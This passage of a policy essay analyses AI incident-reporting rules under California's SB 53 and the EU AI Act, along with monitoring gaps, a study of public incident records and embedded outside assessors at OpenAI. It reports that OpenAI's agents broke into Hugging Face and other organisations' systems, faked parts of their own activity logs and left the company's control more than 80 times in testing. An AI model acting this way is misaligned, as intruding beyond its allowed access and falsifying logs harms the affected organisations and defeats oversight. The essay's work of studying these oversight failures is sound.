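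The developer may never learn of this, because the shop and the cloud provider both have reasons not to disclose it. The EU's rule formally covers ordinary accidents, but a developer can report only the ones it learns about.

If the shop were in Sacramento, the developer would not have to report the error, even if it knew every detail. Nobody stole the model's weights, and a wrong answer is not a loss of control. The harm is also far below the bill's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

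The 24-hour rule is narrower than it sounds for the same reason. It applies only when a critical safety incident has already occurred and threatens someone's life. A user describing violence to a chatbot does not count as such an incident, so the rule would not have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account.

California's SB 53, like the developers' safety frameworks, is limited to extreme harm. This is defensible for a first law, because no office could read a report about every bad answer. But the state will not learn from SB 53 about the failures that affect the most people.

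### Training compute as the trigger

Ansari criticises this kind of law for basing duties on the amount of computing used to train a model. He reviews the EU's threshold, a revoked US executive order and an emerging British code, and finds that none of them covers inference.

Ansari is right about the trigger for these requirements, which is the number of operations used to train a model. Nothing that happens after release changes that number. He gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately. A model trained with 10^24 operations might match it by reasoning for longer or by generating many answers and choosing among them. Because 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, the developer would not have to report incidents to California, and would have to report them to the EU only if the European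 Commission designated the model separately. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much computing the thresholds leave out. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one that uses 200 billion parameters at a time performs about 4 × 10^11. The number of tokens that takes as much computing as California's training threshold is

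10^26 / (4 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^14

or 250 trillion. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would reach this in about eight months, without acquiring any new duty.

However, Ansari's claim that none of these regimes attaches an obligation to inference is too strong. The EU's incident duty concerns harm that a model causes in use, and a model can only cause such harm by producing outputs. SB 53, which his comparison leaves out, also covers incidents after release and risks from internal use. The EU's duties for high-risk systems don't depend on training compute.

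The size of the training run determines who must report, although some of the duties concern what happens after training. The laws impose no duty that grows with use. A developer that serves a thousand people has the same reporting deadline as one that serves 900 million, and neither has to examine a particular share of its traffic.

### What the laws require about a single output

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring evidence about single outputs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Providers and the businesses that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the cleaning shop's customer, whose lawyer wrote 45 days after the answer.

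The Act is most specific about logs for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Someone the police stopped because of a false match could learn a lot from such a log. For most other high-risk systems, the Act specifies the log's purpose but leaves its contents to the provider, so a log might meet the requirement without containing the full text of an answer.

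Two further provisions would help an investigator. A person harmed by certain decisions based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation, because a quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

None of this applies to the shop's chatbot. The Act does require providers to mark text as AI-generated in a way that software can detect, but the mark doesn't have to identify the model, the instructions it received or the safeguards that ran.

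California requires much less. Under the reporting section of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could meet these requirements in one paragraph without attaching a log. Adding information later is optional.

The public will see even less, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Some of that secrecy is sensible, because a report might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. But so few companies train models of this size that hiding which one had an incident may mean leaving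 out the details the others would need to learn from it.

### Promises that become binding

SB 53 gives the safety frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish required documents, failing to report incidents or making materially false statements about compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

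In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company keeps its promises. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers against retaliation, which makes tips more likely, but employees can only report failures they notice.

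SB 53 sets no particular standard for a framework's contents, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include no figures for how much traffic their monitors examine or how much harm the monitors miss. If coverage fell to 90%, a developer that had promised to monitor 99% of its traffic would break its promise, but one that had promised "appropriate" monitoring probably would not. The law therefore gives developers a reason to leave out such figures, although they would be the most useful part of the frameworks.

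Ziosi sees SB 53 as a first step that lets developers choose their own methods and gives public bodies the power to check the results. This is reasonable while nobody knows which methods work best. The checking is the weaker part so far, and *Trust but Verify* says California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The attack that did not meet the threshold

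SB 53 had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The attack caused no deaths or injuries, which rules out most of SB 53's incident categories and leaves only deception. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applied. Even if it did not, the state could have concluded that the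 attack did not raise the risk of catastrophe enough.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own agents had entered other organisations' systems. SB 53 did not cover those cases either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have required yearly audits by outsiders. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He had an interest in saying so, because he was running for Congress partly on his record on AI safety, but the audits would at least have required someone outside OpenAI to examine its practices.

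OpenAI has also changed its position on SB 53. It opposed the bill before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026 it asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### California's lawsuit

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, accusing it of testing dangerous models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He brought his two claims under laws much older than SB 53, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances.

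IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure appears in the complaint, and no incident report had made it public. The cases include far more than attacks on other organisations. Attorney General Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which suggests that a state investigation can reveal much more than a reporting duty with a high threshold.

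The penalties look small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. Bonta has also asked for court orders and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it much more.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Other developers have had similar incidents, which is a good argument for a rule that applies to all developers but a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI monitored its own tests badly. No court has ruled on the allegations.

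### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline usually starts when the developer discovers an incident. The time before the authorities hear of it is therefore

delay = time to detect + time allowed for reporting

and the law limits only the second part. If a developer takes 60 days to notice an intrusion, California's 15 days bring the total to 75. New York's 72 hours would bring it down to 63, which is only 16% less. Better monitoring could save far more time than a shorter deadline. Neither law sets a maximum for the time to detect.

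Whether OpenAI would have met a reporting deadline for the Hugging Face attack depends on the date of discovery. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Counting from that date, if the attack had qualified, California's 15-day deadline would have been 4 August and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, so it would have met California's deadline. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If that counted as discovery, a 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, before the attack took place.

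Lawmakers could deal with this by counting the reporting deadline from when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. More reports would then turn out to be wrong, and an office would have to sort them. Requiring a short notice first, and a fuller report once the developer understands the case, would limit that extra work.

Other incidents took longer to become public. Mission Local describes a case in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Reuters made the case public in September. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

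The Australian case exposes another gap, which is that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agents entered. Reports go to an office in California under SB 53 and to European authorities under the AI Act. The affected organisation has the most urgent need to know, because it may have to change passwords and check what the agents copied. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the organisations affected by its incidents, but it would be better for such organisations to have a right to be notified, with a separate deadline.

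### What public incident records can show

Mumtaz and colleagues tried to measure whether organisations already do the kind of monitoring these laws call for. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news and other reports about AI failures. They excluded deliberate misuse, scams and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the reports for keywords and other signs that an organisation had followed nine provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary NIST framework.

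In 77.1% of the incidents, the paper found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Among the cases to which the reporting duty would apply, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. Organisations were much better at reacting. They had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of the cases.

Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, regulators or other outsiders found the other 456. Full or partial compliance with Article 72 was present in 21 (87.5%) of the incidents that organisations detected themselves, compared with about 24 (5.3%) of those that outsiders found.

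The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers judged compliance with Article 72 by mentions of monitoring in the reports and by how the incident came to light. An organisation whose own monitoring had found the incident was therefore more likely to be counted as compliant. This makes the result weak evidence on whether monitoring improves the rest of an organisation's conduct. The gap was much smaller on the NIST framework, which covers more than monitoring, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

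Mumtaz and colleagues also caution that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in general. They add that the database probably misses many incidents that organisations found and fixed quietly, so the 5% share for internal detection is likely too low. For example, a database of public reports can include only those of OpenAI's 80 losses of control that somebody made public.

The 77.1% figure also doesn't mean that three-quarters of these organisations broke the law, because Article 72 did not yet apply to any of them. Many of the systems would not have counted as high-risk, and some had no connection with the EU. A report that doesn't mention monitoring is also only weak evidence that there was none, because journalists who write about a chatbot's mistake rarely describe the company's monitoring. If all 480 organisations had monitored their systems properly and the reports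 mentioned this 23% of the time, the study would still have found no evidence of monitoring in 77% of cases.

The researchers acknowledge that missing documents may reflect a limit of public reporting rather than a failure by the organisation, though they often call these cases "non-compliant". Their figures are best read as a measure of what the public can see. The results are fairly discouraging, because an outsider who wants to know whether a company was monitoring a system when it failed will usually find no answer in public sources.

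### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Letting outsiders into the company is a more direct way to look for problems. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI had worked with outside testers before, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for its safety claims. The new promise went further because an embedded evaluator could look for problems the company had made no claims about.

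On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
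| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to monitoring. Apollo will examine whether models tried to undermine safeguards during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR and OpenAI also plan a broader test of the monitors, but had not agreed on its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

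Under Apollo's terms for publication, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

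The assessors' access still falls well short of an employee's. METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Under the November agreements, the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages and can speak only to some of its staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, all closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things.

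An earlier review shows why the scope matters. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Mother Jones reports that they spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong. The investigators could establish a lot about what the agents in the attack did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

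Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments in the November agreements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessments also concentrate on models in training and internal use. None is set up to sample customers' conversations and check whether the classifiers ran, so the woman in hospital could learn nothing from them about the answer she received.

Goodfire's independence is also in some doubt. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. A firm that helps repair a system is badly placed to judge it for the public, though Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer.

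### Auditors without a law behind them

OpenAI also links these assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it committed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

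A listed company chooses and pays its financial auditor, much as OpenAI chooses its assessors. But the law requires the audit, professional standards set what it must cover, and the auditor can lose the right to practise for doing it badly. The accord requires an auditor but provides none of these supports, so a company that disliked the assessor's questions could narrow the scope of the next assessment or end it.

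Anthropic has not promised the external reviewers of its Risk Reports any logs of live traffic. Evaluators with employee-level access could ask for those logs and check, for example, whether the classifiers ran on every request they should have screened. Anthropic's terms will determine whether the evaluators may publish the result, because SB 53 does not require an outside audit.
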